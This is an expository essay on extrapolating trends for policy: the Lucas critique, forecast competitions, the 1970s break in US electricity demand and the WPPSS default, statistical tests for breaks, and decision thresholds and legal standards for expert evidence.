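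During the 1970s, for example, the Bank of England penalized banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Companies responded by issuing bills that banks guaranteed, which investors could hold instead of deposits. As a result, the official measure of the money supply understated the growth of credit, and the measure jumped when the Bank removed the penalties in 1980.

An official can guard against this by checking the target against other measures that nobody has a reason to manipulate, and the same precaution applies to AI benchmarks. However, checking more measures of inflation would not have prevented the Phillips curve from failing.

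### How far the relationships moved

Lucas gave reasons to expect that estimated relationships would shift, but no general measure of how far or how fast. If they shift slowly, a government might safely use the old estimates for a few years. Lucas agreed that people would adapt slowly in most cases, but warned that some policies cause immediate jumps in these relationships. A temporary income tax surcharge, for instance, immediately changes how much people spend out of each dollar of after-tax income.

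The Federal Reserve provided a test in October 1979, when it changed policy under Paul Volcker to bring inflation down. In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard found little evidence that the new policy had directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but it had clearly affected the relationship between short-term and long-term interest rates. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, which covers a longer period, Alogoskoufis and Smith found large shifts in British and American wage equations when the behavior of inflation changed. The two main shifts coincided with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the breakdown of the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates in the late 1960s.

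The speed of the shift plausibly depends on who has to notice the new policy and how much they lose by ignoring it. Bond traders lose money within days if they misjudge the central bank. Wage contracts can last for years, and after a decade of rising inflation, workers and employers had reason to doubt a promise to end it. If this explanation is right, the Phillips curve may have been stable enough in 1980 to forecast the next year, but not to support a plan that depended on the trade-off lasting a decade.

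### Forecasts that are hard to beat

A causal model may forecast poorly even when its builders have thought carefully about expectations. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested three leading models that explained exchange rates by money supplies, incomes, interest rates, expected inflation and, in one case, trade balances. Their data began in March 1973, when the major currencies had started to float. From November 1976 they re-estimated each model every month, using only the exchange rates known by then, and forecast up to 12 months ahead. They compared the results with a random walk without drift, which predicts that the exchange rate will stay where it is.

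They also gave the causal models the actual future values of the inputs, which no real forecaster has. The models still did no better than the forecast of no change. The table shows typical errors (root mean square errors, in approximate percentages) at 12 months for one version of the models, which used price levels in place of money supplies.

| Dollar exchange rate | No-change forecast | Best of three causal models | Worst of three causal models |
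|---|---|---|---|
| German mark | 13.0 | 15.3 | 17.5 |
| Japanese yen | 18.3 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| British pound | 10.0 | 12.3 | 14.8 |
| Weighted average of currencies | 8.7 | 9.5 | 10.5 |

A few variants did better for one exchange rate or another, but none did so consistently. This result only partly supports simple extrapolation, though people often cite it in favor. Meese and Rogoff also tested a random walk *with* drift, the rule that worked well for technology costs. Adding drift made the forecasts slightly better for the pound at six and 12 months but much worse for the yen. Exchange rates had no dependable trend to extrapolate, and Meese and Rogoff wrote that the winning forecast, the random walk without drift, "does not predict well".

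Later research has qualified the result without overturning it. Engel, Mark and West, in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think*, argue that beating a random walk is too strict a test. If traders already use everything they know about future interest rates and incomes, today's exchange rate reflects it, and a correct model will have little left to predict. They also found that forecasts improved at long lead times and when they estimated the models on many countries together. VoxEU's *Are exchange rates predictable?*, which summarizes a survey of the literature, answers "It depends" and names the random walk without drift as the toughest benchmark. Jackson and Magkonis (2024) collected 8,413 published forecast errors for *Exchange Rate Predictability Fact or Fiction?* and concluded that certain models and methods can beat it.

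Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, found that a standard model fit the data poorly from the 1970s to the early 1990s and has fit increasingly well since. They credit central banks' adoption of inflation targets. Their evidence is about fit, which is easier to achieve than a good forecast. But if they are right, a change in policy altered an economic relationship, as Lucas would have expected, and in this case made it more reliable.

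The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis tested simple methods on a much larger scale in the Makridakis, or "M", competitions. According to the Makridakis Open Forecasting Center's *M1 competition*, they began because statisticians refused to believe a 1979 paper by Makridakis and Michèle Hibon, which reported that simple methods did well against sophisticated ones. In the first competition, published in 1982, experts forecast up to 1,001 series whose later values the organizers had withheld. Simple methods again did well, and the ranking of methods depended on how far ahead they were forecasting. The statistician Paul Newbold objected that a single competition could not settle such a complex issue. Armstrong's *Forecasting by Extrapolation* (1984) reviewed 25 years of research and concluded, much as the organizers had, that sophisticated extrapolation had brought a negligible gain in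 accuracy.

The third competition, with 3,003 series, confirmed the advantage of simple methods in 2000, but that advantage has since shrunk. The fourth, held in 2018, used 100,000 series. Pure machine-learning methods did badly, but the winner combined a neural network that learned from many series at once with exponential smoothing, an old technique that averages past values and gives recent ones more weight. In the fifth competition, on Walmart's sales, machine-learning methods took the top places. Complex methods therefore seem to need many related series. A regulator with one short series faces conditions closer to those of the early competitions. However, most of the entries in those competitions were extrapolations, so the results show more about how simple extrapolation compares with complex extrapolation than about how either compares with causal models.

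The sixth and latest published competition tested whether better forecasts lead to better decisions. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes 12 live rounds of four weeks each, starting in March 2022, on 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. Each team estimated the probability that each asset's return would rank in the top fifth of the 100, the next fifth, and so on, and chose how much to invest in each asset.

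Makridakis and colleagues found no clear connection between how well teams forecast and how well they invested. On average, the best forecasters built relatively inefficient portfolios, and the best investors submitted less accurate forecasts. Among the top teams, only 23% beat the forecasting benchmark, and a team's rank in forecasting accounted for about 10% of the variation in its rank in investing. Accuracy was a poor guide to who would invest well, although one year of market returns contains a lot of luck, which would weaken any real connection, and nobody had to invest according to their own forecasts.

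### Forecasting an outcome and choosing a policy

An importer who must pay a Japanese supplier in yen next month can sensibly budget using the no-change forecast, with an allowance for its errors. The same forecast can't help a central bank decide whether to raise its interest rate to strengthen its currency. Interest rates don't appear in the forecast, so its prediction is the same whether or not the bank raises its rate. A causal model does give different predictions for the two choices, but its poor forecasting record is a reason to doubt them.

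More accurate forecasts can even lead to worse policy. In *The Forecast Trap*, Boettiger (2022) simulated a fishery with five interacting species and gave two simplified models of it to a manager who wanted to protect cormorants and earn money from the fish. Model A forecast the populations accurately, but the policy based on it achieved 38% of the attainable benefit. The policy based on Model B, which forecast the populations poorly, was almost the best possible.

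A second simulation, with one species, shows why. Fish stocks grow slowly when they are small, because few fish are breeding, and when they are large, because food is short. To catch as many fish as possible year after year, the manager should hold the stock at the size where it grows fastest and catch each year's growth. The policy depends only on that size. The figures below are invented and in thousands of tons.

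| Stock size | True yearly growth | Growth according to model A | Growth according to model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 50 | 10 | 8.5 | 5 |
| 70 | 8 | 7.5 | 4 |

Model A's forecasts are wrong by 1 on average and model B's by more than 4, so any comparison of forecasts will favor model A. But model A predicts that growth peaks at a stock of 30, and a manager who relies on it will hold the stock there and catch 8 a year. A manager who relies on model B will hold the stock at 50 and catch 10. The first manager will also see little sign of a mistake, because the expected catch was 9, while the second will catch twice the 5 that model B predicted.

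Collecting more data does not necessarily help. In one of Boettiger's simulations, a fishery manager began 99% confident in the model that led to the better policy, compared each year's forecasts with the outcome, and switched to the more accurate model after a single round. Catches and fish stocks both ended up lower than if the manager had learned nothing.

Boettiger's examples are simulations, so they do not show how common the problem is. Accuracy also still matters. A perfectly correct model would on average forecast at least as well as any other and would also give the best policy, so the trap arises only when every available model is wrong in some way, as is usual in practice. One way to escape it is to try a policy that none of the models recommends, such as a few years of smaller catches, and see whether the stock grows faster than expected.

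The fish do not anticipate the manager's policy and adjust to it, so this problem is separate from the Lucas critique. In both cases, though, the decision depends on how outcomes differ between policies. A trend can be admissible as a description of what happens without a measure, but showing the measure's effect requires separate evidence.

### Taking a causal finding somewhere new

Such evidence can come from a place that has already tried the policy. Philosophers of science also use the word "extrapolation" for this step, which applies a causal finding from one population to another rather than continuing a trend. Nancy Cartwright has used class sizes as an example. In the 1980s an experiment in Tennessee found that children learned more in smaller classes. California cut class sizes across the state in 1996, but it had to hire many inexperienced teachers to do so and did not get the improvement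 the experiment had led people to expect.

If teacher quality were the only difference, an analyst could measure it in both states and adjust the forecast. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that this works only if teacher quality matters in the same way in both places. Extra lessons, for example, might help pupils in one school system and harm them in another where classmates mock those who attend. To rule that out, the analyst has to learn how teaching affects pupils in the new setting. But an analyst who knew enough about that could work out the policy's effect there without the original experiment. Philosophers call this the *extrapolator's circle*.

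Daniel Steel proposed a way around this problem. Researchers trace the causal process in the population they have studied, then compare the two populations only at the late stages through which any effect must pass. Steel's example is whether aflatoxin, a mold toxin that causes cancer in several animal species, also causes it in humans. Khosrowi accepts that the method may work there, because people had already eaten the toxin and researchers could look for its effects. But when nobody in the new setting has experienced a policy, there are no such effects to examine, and existing statistics may not show how people will respond. Khosrowi therefore suggests that economists also use qualitative evidence. For instance, before copying Charlottesville's garbage fee, another town could find out where its residents could dump their trash for free.

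## How trends break

The Phillips curve broke down during the 1970s, and so did a much steadier American trend, the growth of electricity demand. Utilities had ordered power plants assuming this growth would continue. Several causes combined to end it, and forecasters took about a decade to accept the change.

### Electricity demand after 1973

The load on American utilities grew by 7.1% a year from 1960 to 1972 but by 2.6% a year from 1973 to 1982, according to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Most utilities in the early 1970s forecast with simple trend lines that ignored both economic growth and the price of electricity. Over ten years, demand grows by 99% at 7.1% a year and by 29% at 2.6%, so a utility that planned for the first rate and got the second would have overestimated demand by 54%.

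BNN Bloomberg (2021) describes a United Nations projection from the 1950s that assumed world demand would grow by just over 7% a year until 1975. Its figure for 1975, made more than 20 years ahead, was only 7% too low, but its figure for 2000 was almost 49% too high.

The real price of American electricity fell for 20 years, then rose by about 4% a year from 1970 to 1982, or 60% in all, while the economy slowed. *NERC summary load forecasts*, a review of the industry's forecasts from 1974 to 1983, suggests that forecasters failed to foresee the slowdown and either expected prices to fall back or underestimated how much prices affect demand.

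Utilities had ordered 246 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. By 1983 they had canceled about 110 gigawatts, or more than 100 reactors, after spending almost $10 billion at 26 of the sites. They also finished many plants they did not yet need. Their reserve margin, the excess of available capacity over peak demand, rose from about 21% in 1973 to a high of about 37%. Slower demand was only one reason for the cancellations. Many utilities were also short of money, and the cost of a nuclear plant had risen more than fivefold after adjusting for inflation.

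The worst financial failure came in the Pacific Northwest. The Washington Public Power Supply System built power plants for the region's public utilities, and in 1974 it agreed to build its fourth and fifth reactors by 1982. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council reports that in June 1976 the federal Bonneville Power Administration, which sold the region's hydroelectric power, warned utilities that it could not cover the growth in their demand by the mid-1980s. A month later, 88 of them agreed to pay for the two reactors even if the Supply System never finished them.

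The original cost estimate for both reactors was $2.25 billion, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions* (1988). By May 1981 the Supply System had borrowed that amount, the reactors were about 16% and 11% complete, and the estimate had reached almost $12 billion. Work stopped, and the Supply System abandoned both reactors in January 1982. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the authority to sign the agreements. Two months later the Supply System defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history.

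The SEC names the court rulings as the cause of the default. A better demand forecast would not have made the contracts valid, but the utilities would have had little reason to sign them without a forecast of shortages. In 1974 the region's utilities forecast that they would need 18,257 megawatts on average in 1980–81. Actual use was 14,830 megawatts, and the difference was about twice the expected average output of the two reactors. According to the SEC, even the forecast for 1980–81 made in 1980 was 10% too high.

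### Why the forecasters were slow to adjust

Utilities across the country noticed that demand had slowed, but they cut their forecasts too gradually. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) collected their ten-year growth projections, which averaged 5.7% a year in 1977, 4.0% in 1980, 3.0% in 1982 and 2.2% in 1985, according to a chart from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Plotted together, the successive forecasts spread out like a fan, hence the title of Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*.

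The utilities could have learned from the direction of the revisions. A forecaster who uses all the available information should be about as likely to revise up as down. The average in NREL's chart fell eight times in a row from 1977 to 1985, which would happen once in 256 tries if each direction were equally likely. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster is still giving too much weight to an old belief.

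The first bad years had an obvious temporary explanation in the oil embargo of 1973–74 and the recession that followed, and utilities kept building until they accepted that slow growth was normal. Utilities also have a duty to supply their customers, so their managers may worry more about a shortage than a surplus.

In the Northwest, the way utilities assembled the forecast made errors harder to find. A regional committee added up the utilities' forecasts and checked only the arithmetic. For many small utilities, the only written guidance was a manual from 1965. If a company was considering sites in several districts for one factory, each utility might count the factory in its forecast. Bonneville prepared the forecasts for many small utilities, which passed them to the committee, and the committee reported the total back to Bonneville. GAO, the congressional audit office, found in 1982 that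 Bonneville had defended the regional forecast when it endorsed new plants. Ascher warns that agreement between forecasts does not show they are reliable, because forecasters often share outlooks, methods and data.

The region's forecasters also assumed that electricity was so cheap that people wouldn't use less of it if the price rose. Seattle commissioned an independent study, *Energy 1990*, which predicted in January 1976 that consumption would fall as the price rose and that conservation could replace some new plants. The city council declined to join the project in July, the same month that the 88 other utilities signed. Between 1979 and 1983 Bonneville raised its rates more than sixfold to cover the cost of the Supply System's first three reactors. The forecast had justified the building program, and the resulting rate increases gave people a strong reason to use less electricity than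 forecast.

Ascher had described this kind of failure in his 1978 book *Forecasting: An Appraisal for Policy-Makers and Planners*, which compared past forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transportation and technology. He concluded that accuracy depended mostly on *core assumptions*, the forecaster's basic beliefs about the conditions surrounding a trend, and much less on the choice of method. He called the habit of keeping an assumption after the data have contradicted it "assumption drag". A more elaborate model would not have helped the Northwest if its users had set the effect of price to zero. Because forecasters chose their methods and assumptions together, Ascher's comparison cannot separate the two effects as cleanly as an experiment could. It still gives a reviewer good reason to ask when anyone last tested a forecast's assumptions.

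### Six causes, and how to look for them

The table lists the main causes of breaks and, for each, a check that an analyst could make while the trend still holds. The last two can make a trend appear to break when the underlying process has not changed.

| Cause | Example | Check to make in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The series reaches a ceiling | Duckweed covers its pond | Measure the limit separately and count the doublings left |
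| An input stops growing | Electricity stopped getting cheaper around 1970 | Project each input on its own |
| One part of a composite trend fails | Chip designers could no longer speed up clocks by dividing work into smaller steps | Split the series and extrapolate each part |
| People respond to the trend or the policy | Sellers came to expect inflation, and the Phillips curve shifted | Ask who would lose if the trend continued, and what they could do about it |
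| The measure changes or saturates | Test scores approach 100% | Apply a second measure to the same cases |
| Someone picked the series because it looked smooth | A random series rises ten years in a row | Find out how many series the person looked at |

Even a rough estimate of a ceiling can be useful. The number of doublings left is log₂(*L*/*y*), where *L* is the ceiling and *y* is the present level. If 5% of households own a device and the share doubles every year, at most 4.3 doublings remain before it reaches 100%. If only half of households will ever want one, at most 3.3 remain. A twofold error in the ceiling therefore moves the latest date at which exponential growth could end by one doubling time, though growth usually slows before then.

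Inputs often have ceilings that the main series does not reveal. Suppose spending on some technology equals 0.1% of the economy and grows by 40% a year, while the economy grows by 3%. Spending reaches 1% of the economy in seven and a half years and 10% in fifteen. An analyst who thinks nobody will spend 10% of the economy on the technology has reason to expect the trend to slow within fifteen years, even if the series shows no sign of it.

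How a composite trend changes depends on whether its parts multiply or add. When they multiply, their growth rates roughly add, so growth slows as soon as one part stalls. When they add, the total can speed up even if each part keeps growing at the same rate. For example, if a total starts as two equal parts, one constant and the other growing by 14% a year, it grows by 7% in the first year but by about 11% a year after a decade, because the growing part has become most of the total.

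A measure can exaggerate a change or hide it. In 1993 US health authorities broadened the definition of AIDS, and reported cases roughly doubled in a year without a matching rise in illness. Test scores can hide progress as they near the maximum. Someone who halves their error rate every year might score 50%, 75%, 87.5% and then about 94%. The yearly gains shrink from 25 points to about 6, even though errors are still halving. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect test-taker will score about 95%.

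Selection is the easiest cause to overlook because it can't be detected from the chosen series alone. Among 1,000 series that are equally likely to rise or fall each year, about one will rise for ten years in a row. Anyone who searches for a reliable trend will find that series, and its chance of rising in the eleventh year is still one half.

These checks can show that a trend is vulnerable, but seldom when it will break. Ascher notes that researchers can write equations for a sudden environmental change but can't determine from them the threshold at which it will happen. The best approach may be to try a range of plausible thresholds and see how much the forecast varies.

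### Upward breaks

A new method can speed up a trend, and a regulator who planned for the old pace will be late. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives several examples. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. After researchers discovered a new family of materials in the 1980s, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. In 1956, the yearly increase in the airspeed record went from 16 to 129 miles per hour. METR's time horizons have also risen faster since 2024.

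Growth can also accelerate because of a feedback loop, in which the thing that grows helps to produce more growth. If the percentage growth rate of a quantity *y* is proportional to *y*, instead of constant as in an exponential, then

growth per unit of time = *k* × *y*²,

and the solution is a hyperbola, *y* = 1 / (1 − *kt*), for a series that starts at 1. With *k* at 0.07 a year, growth starts at 7% a year, but by year seven it is almost 14%, and the formula reaches infinity after 14.3 years. No real quantity does that, so some limit must take over first. An analyst can look for such a loop by asking whether the output is also an input, and by checking whether the doubling time is getting shorter.

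### How often trends break

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) also tried to count sudden jumps in technology. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record rises by two units a year until it reaches 600, and the next data point, five years later, is 800. That increase equals 100 years of progress at the previous rate. Since it took five years, the jump is 95 years.

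| Type of jump | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 20 (53%) |
| More than 100 years | 15 (39%) |
| More than 100 years, and a clear departure from the earlier trend | 12 (32%) |

Nuclear weapons increased the energy released per weight of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. Chess program ratings and particle accelerator energies never jumped by even ten years' worth of progress.

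The 32% is a loose upper bound because the researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, starting from about 90 suggestions of possible cases (AI Impacts 2019). *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. If a third of those would meet the stricter standard, as its author supposes, the rate is 8%. Both figures are shares of the cases studied, not yearly rates. AI Impacts found an average of about one large, clear jump per trend every thousand years, but some of its records have few data points over long periods, so researchers could easily have missed a jump.

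The number of jumps found also depends on the curve assumed. For the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships, AI Impacts found 11 jumps of more than ten years' progress when it assumed a linear or exponential trend, and none when it fitted a hyperbola. It counted only upward jumps, so a regulator cannot use the count to estimate how often growth stops. A jump may also leave the later rate of progress unchanged, in which case it is not a structural break in the sense used here.

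In 1996 James Stock and Mark Watson found widespread instability among 76 monthly series on the American economy and the 5,700 relationships in which one series helps to forecast another. Forecasting methods designed to adapt to this instability were at best slightly more accurate than ordinary ones. Knowing that breaks are common in economic data therefore does not make them easy to forecast.

### Why statistical tests find breaks late

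The simplest test for a break, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, fits a model separately to the data before and after a suspected date. It then asks whether the two fits differ by more than chance would explain. For a growth rate, this amounts to comparing two averages:

*z* = (old average − new average) / (σ × √(1/*m* + 1/*n*)).

Here *m* and *n* are the numbers of years before and after the date, and σ is the standard deviation of yearly growth around its average. The table shows the value of *z* that an analyst should expect for the fall in electricity growth from 7.1% to 2.6%, with 12 earlier years and an assumed σ of 3 percentage points.

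| Years since the break | Expected *z* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 3.0 |

An analyst who named the right break date in advance could use the conventional threshold of 1.96 and would expect to reach it after two years. Usually nobody knows the date, so the analyst tries every possible one and keeps the largest *z*, which will often be high by chance. In 1993 Donald Andrews calculated thresholds that allow for this search. The threshold for a change in a single average is about 3, which raises the expected wait to six years, and random variation will make it longer in about half of cases. The standard test also excludes dates in the first and last 15% of the record, because too few observations lie on one side of them. It therefore does not check for breaks in the most recent years, which are usually the ones a regulator cares about.

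An analyst may never be able to detect a smaller break. If growth had fallen by half as much, the expected *z* could not exceed 2.6 no matter how many years the analyst waited, because 12 years of earlier data are too few to estimate the old average precisely.

Other tests monitor a series as new data arrive. The CUSUM test, for example, adds up successive forecast errors and signals a break when the total leaves a set band. But repeated testing causes false alarms. If the chance of one is 5% each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 64%. A wider band prevents most false alarms but takes longer to detect real breaks.

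Since the 1990s the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry have studied forecast errors by source, such as a wrong equation, poor data or a change in the process being forecast. Their mathematical analysis and simulations indicate that the most damaging source is a *location shift*, an unexpected change in the average level or growth rate of a series. A model built around the old average keeps predicting a return to it, so it keeps missing in the same direction. A forecaster who projects last year's growth misses the shift once and then adapts.

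With the electricity figures, the typical error of a one-year forecast (the root mean square) would be as follows.

| Forecast | No break | After the first year of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 earlier years | 3.1 points | 5.5 points |
| Last year's growth | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |

Because the second method adapts quickly, it also copies last year's random variation into the forecast, which makes it worse while the trend holds. Clements and Hendry's work helps to explain why crude forecasts often beat causal models in economics. Most of their evidence comes from that field, and their remedy works only after the break has happened.

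The Supply System allowed about eight years to build a reactor. A utility that waited six years for statistical proof of a slowdown would have learned of it when the reactor was supposed to be nearly finished. Two years of weak growth and a run of downward revisions would have been much weaker evidence, but the utility would have had it before most of the money was spent.

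## How much evidence a policy needs

A utility that stopped building reactors in 1975, after two years of weak growth in demand, would have acted on little evidence. Whether it should have stopped depends on how harmful an unneeded reactor would have been compared with a shortage of electricity. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have each worked out how the harm from a possible mistake should affect the amount of evidence required.

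### Inductive risk

*Inductive risk* is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values*, traces the term to the philosopher Carl Hempel, but the best-known argument about it is Richard Rudner's, from 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision must depend on how bad a mistake would be. Certifying that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison should require stronger evidence than certifying a batch of belt buckles.

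A toxicologist testing whether a chemical causes cancer faces the same choice. With a fixed amount of data, a looser threshold for statistical significance means clearing fewer harmful chemicals but wrongly flagging more harmless ones, and a stricter threshold has the opposite effect.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child and a veterinarian about to inoculate a monkey need different standards of safety, so no single verdict on the batch can suit both. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report the probability that the batch is safe and leave the decision to the people who will use it.

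Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that 3% is the right figure. That is not quite convincing, since stating a degree of belief is different from accepting a hypothesis about it. Douglas gives a better answer by arguing that scientists make risky choices long before they reach a probability. In the dioxin research that Douglas studied, pathologists who examined slides of the same rat livers at different times counted different numbers of tumors. Someone had to decide how to classify the borderline cases, and each way made one kind of error more likely.

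Forecasters make similar choices. Farmer and Lafond had to decide which technologies to leave out of their hindcasts before they could calculate any error, and the IPCC chose the word "likely" for a sea-level range that contained 90% of the calculated outcomes. Jeffrey's division of labor is still a sensible aim, but an official who receives a probability also needs to know which choices it depends on and how much different choices would change it.

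### A threshold for acting

If a probability is available, a simple rule shows how high it must be. Meteorologists use a version of it to decide, for instance, when a city should salt its roads. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *L* the loss if the harm occurs, *C* the cost of a protective measure, and *e* the share of the loss that the measure averts. Without the measure, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the total expected cost is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. The measure is worth taking when the second figure is smaller, which happens when

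*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

A measure is worth taking if the probability of the loss is higher than the measure's cost divided by the loss it would avert. For a measure that costs 2 and would avert half of a loss of 100, that threshold is 2/50, or 4%.

| Probability of harm | Expected cost without the measure | Expected cost with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 3 |
| 4% | 4 | 4 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 |

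The rule makes Rudner's argument quantitative. An unnecessary measure wastes 2. Failing to act when the harm is coming causes a net loss of 48, because the measure would have saved 50 at a cost of 2. The second loss is 24 times the first, so the regulator should act unless the odds against harm are longer than 24 to 1, which is the same 4% probability threshold as before.

Suppose harm will follow only if a trend continues, and the trend has a 10% chance of continuing. The measure in the example is still worth taking. If it cost 20 instead of 2, the threshold would be 40%, and a 10% chance would not be enough.

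The trend helps to estimate *p* but not the other three numbers. If the measure averts 5% of the loss instead of 50%, the threshold rises to 40%. The rule also counts a 1% chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 1. People who are more averse to disasters than this implies should act at a lower probability.

### The value of waiting

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but a regulator can often wait and learn more before deciding. Suppose that after waiting a year, the regulator would know for certain whether the harm is coming, and that a measure adopted then would avert 40% of the loss instead of 50%. Waiting costs nothing if no harm is coming. If harm is coming, the regulator pays 2 for the measure and suffers the remaining loss of 60, so the expected cost of waiting is 62*p*. The expected cost of acting now is 2 + 50*p*. Acting now is cheaper only if *p* exceeds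 2/12, or about 17%.

Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open its option value. Here, that advantage is the chance to avoid paying for an unnecessary measure. It is smaller if delay makes the measure much less effective, or if the regulator can undo the measure and recover most of its cost.

| What the regulator can do | Act now if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| Act now or never | 4% |
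| Wait a year, then avert 40% of the loss | 17% |
| Wait a year, then avert only 10% | 5% |
| Wait a year, then avert 40%; or act now and recover 1.5 of the cost if no harm is coming | 5% |

In the last row, acting now costs 52 if the harm is coming and only 0.5 if it isn't. Cheap, reversible measures, such as a duty to report data, therefore need much less evidence than expensive ones that are hard to undo. But a measure that looks reversible can be hard to repeal. A company that has spent heavily to comply with a rule may fight to keep it, because repeal would help new competitors.

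These thresholds also rest on the assumption that a year of waiting settles the question, which is often false for growth curves. In the earlier example of two curves with the same past, waiting from step 4 to step 6 widens the gap between the exponential and the lower logistic only to about 6%, while the series roughly quadruples. Waiting has no option value if it cannot change the decision, and the regulator still faces the consequences of the delay.

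### When no probability can be trusted

Sometimes the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, or no probability at all. The economist Charles Manski has criticized analysts for hiding this behind what he calls "incredible certitude". He cites the Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress a single figure for a bill's effect on the budget over ten years, although nobody could know it so precisely. Another of his examples is "wishful extrapolation", in which an analyst assumes that a finding will hold in new conditions because the assumption is convenient. Manski argues that stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions but make them less credible.

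A range can still be enough for a decision. If a regulator can defend only a range of 10% to 60% for the probability of harm, the whole range is above the 4% threshold, so narrowing it would not change the decision. A range of 1% to 10% is harder to act on because it includes the threshold. Reporting only its midpoint, 5.5%, would wrongly suggest that the case for action is settled.

One way to choose in such a case is to minimize the largest possible regret, which is the difference between an option's expected cost and that of the best option. If the true probability is 1%, acting has an expected cost 1.5 higher than doing nothing. If it is 10%, doing nothing costs 3 more than acting. Acting has the smaller maximum regret, so the rule favors it. If the range were 0% to 6%, the rule would favor doing nothing. The result depends on the ends of the range, so anyone who can add an extreme scenario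 can change it.

*Robust decision-making*, a method from researchers at the RAND Corporation, starts with a proposed policy, such as a plan for a reservoir, rather than a forecast. Analysts simulate the plan in hundreds or thousands of futures with different rainfall, demand and costs, then look for the conditions that its failures have in common. If the plan fails mainly when demand grows by more than 3% a year and rainfall declines, the planners can add a measure for that case and run the simulations again. They don't have to judge whether any conditions are likely enough to matter until the end, when they know which ones make the plan fail.

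The method is useful for finding weaknesses, but someone still has to judge which futures to simulate and what counts as failure. A plan that fails in 5% of the simulations doesn't necessarily have a 5% chance of failing, because nobody has shown that the simulated futures are equally likely.

### What a court asks of an expert

American courts decide whether a jury may hear an expert separately from whether the expert is right. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal trial judges to exclude unreliable scientific testimony. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), the federal rule on expert witnesses, list the factors the Court suggested: whether the method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. No factor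 is decisive. An extrapolation of solar costs would do well on testing and error rates, thanks to thousands of hindcasts, while the case for a new chart with no forecasting record would have to rest on the other factors.

The leading case on extrapolation is the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician in Thomasville, Georgia, often had to put his hands into the fluid that cooled the city's transformers. Chemicals called PCBs had contaminated some of the fluid. Joiner, who had smoked for about eight years, developed lung cancer, and his experts testified that PCBs had contributed to it.

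The experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed cancer after researchers injected massive doses of PCBs into their stomachs or abdomens. Joiner was an adult whose alleged exposure was far lower, and he had a different type of cancer. No study had found that PCBs caused cancer in adult mice, and one expert admitted that none had found it in any other species. The four studies of people were little better, and one of them covered workers who had inhaled or touched mineral oil and did not mention PCBs.

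The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony. It accepted that experts "commonly extrapolate from existing data", but said a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. The Court said the issue was whether the studies in this case supported the experts' opinions, while Joiner had argued as though it were whether animal studies can ever support an expert's opinion. Disputes about trends often go wrong in the same way, with one side defending extrapolation in general when the other has asked about a particular step.

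An amendment to Rule 702, effective December 1, 2023, requires the party offering an expert to show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and that the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods. Capra, the rules committee's reporter, explains in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024) that the standard of proof was not new, but many courts had been ignoring it and leaving the jury to weigh weaknesses in an expert's data or reasoning. The committee also wanted to stop experts from overstating their conclusions, but it rejected an explicit ban after the Department of Justice objected.

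The "more likely than not" standard applies to the reliability of the testimony. Under the notes to the rule, reliability is a lower standard than correctness. A forecaster could testify that a harm has a 10% chance of occurring if the method behind that figure is probably reliable. But the forecaster would have trouble using five-year hindcasts to justify a confident 20-year forecast. Exclusion remains the exception, and the usual remedy for weak but admissible evidence is cross-examination.

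### What a court asks of an agency

Rule 702 governs court testimony and does not apply when an agency writes a regulation. Justice John Paul Stevens, who dissented from part of *Joiner*, noted that the Environmental Protection Agency assesses risks by weighing many studies together, much as Joiner's experts had. The difference in treatment makes sense because Joiner had to show that PCBs had contributed to his own cancer, whereas an agency may have the power to protect a large population from a risk that will harm few of its members.

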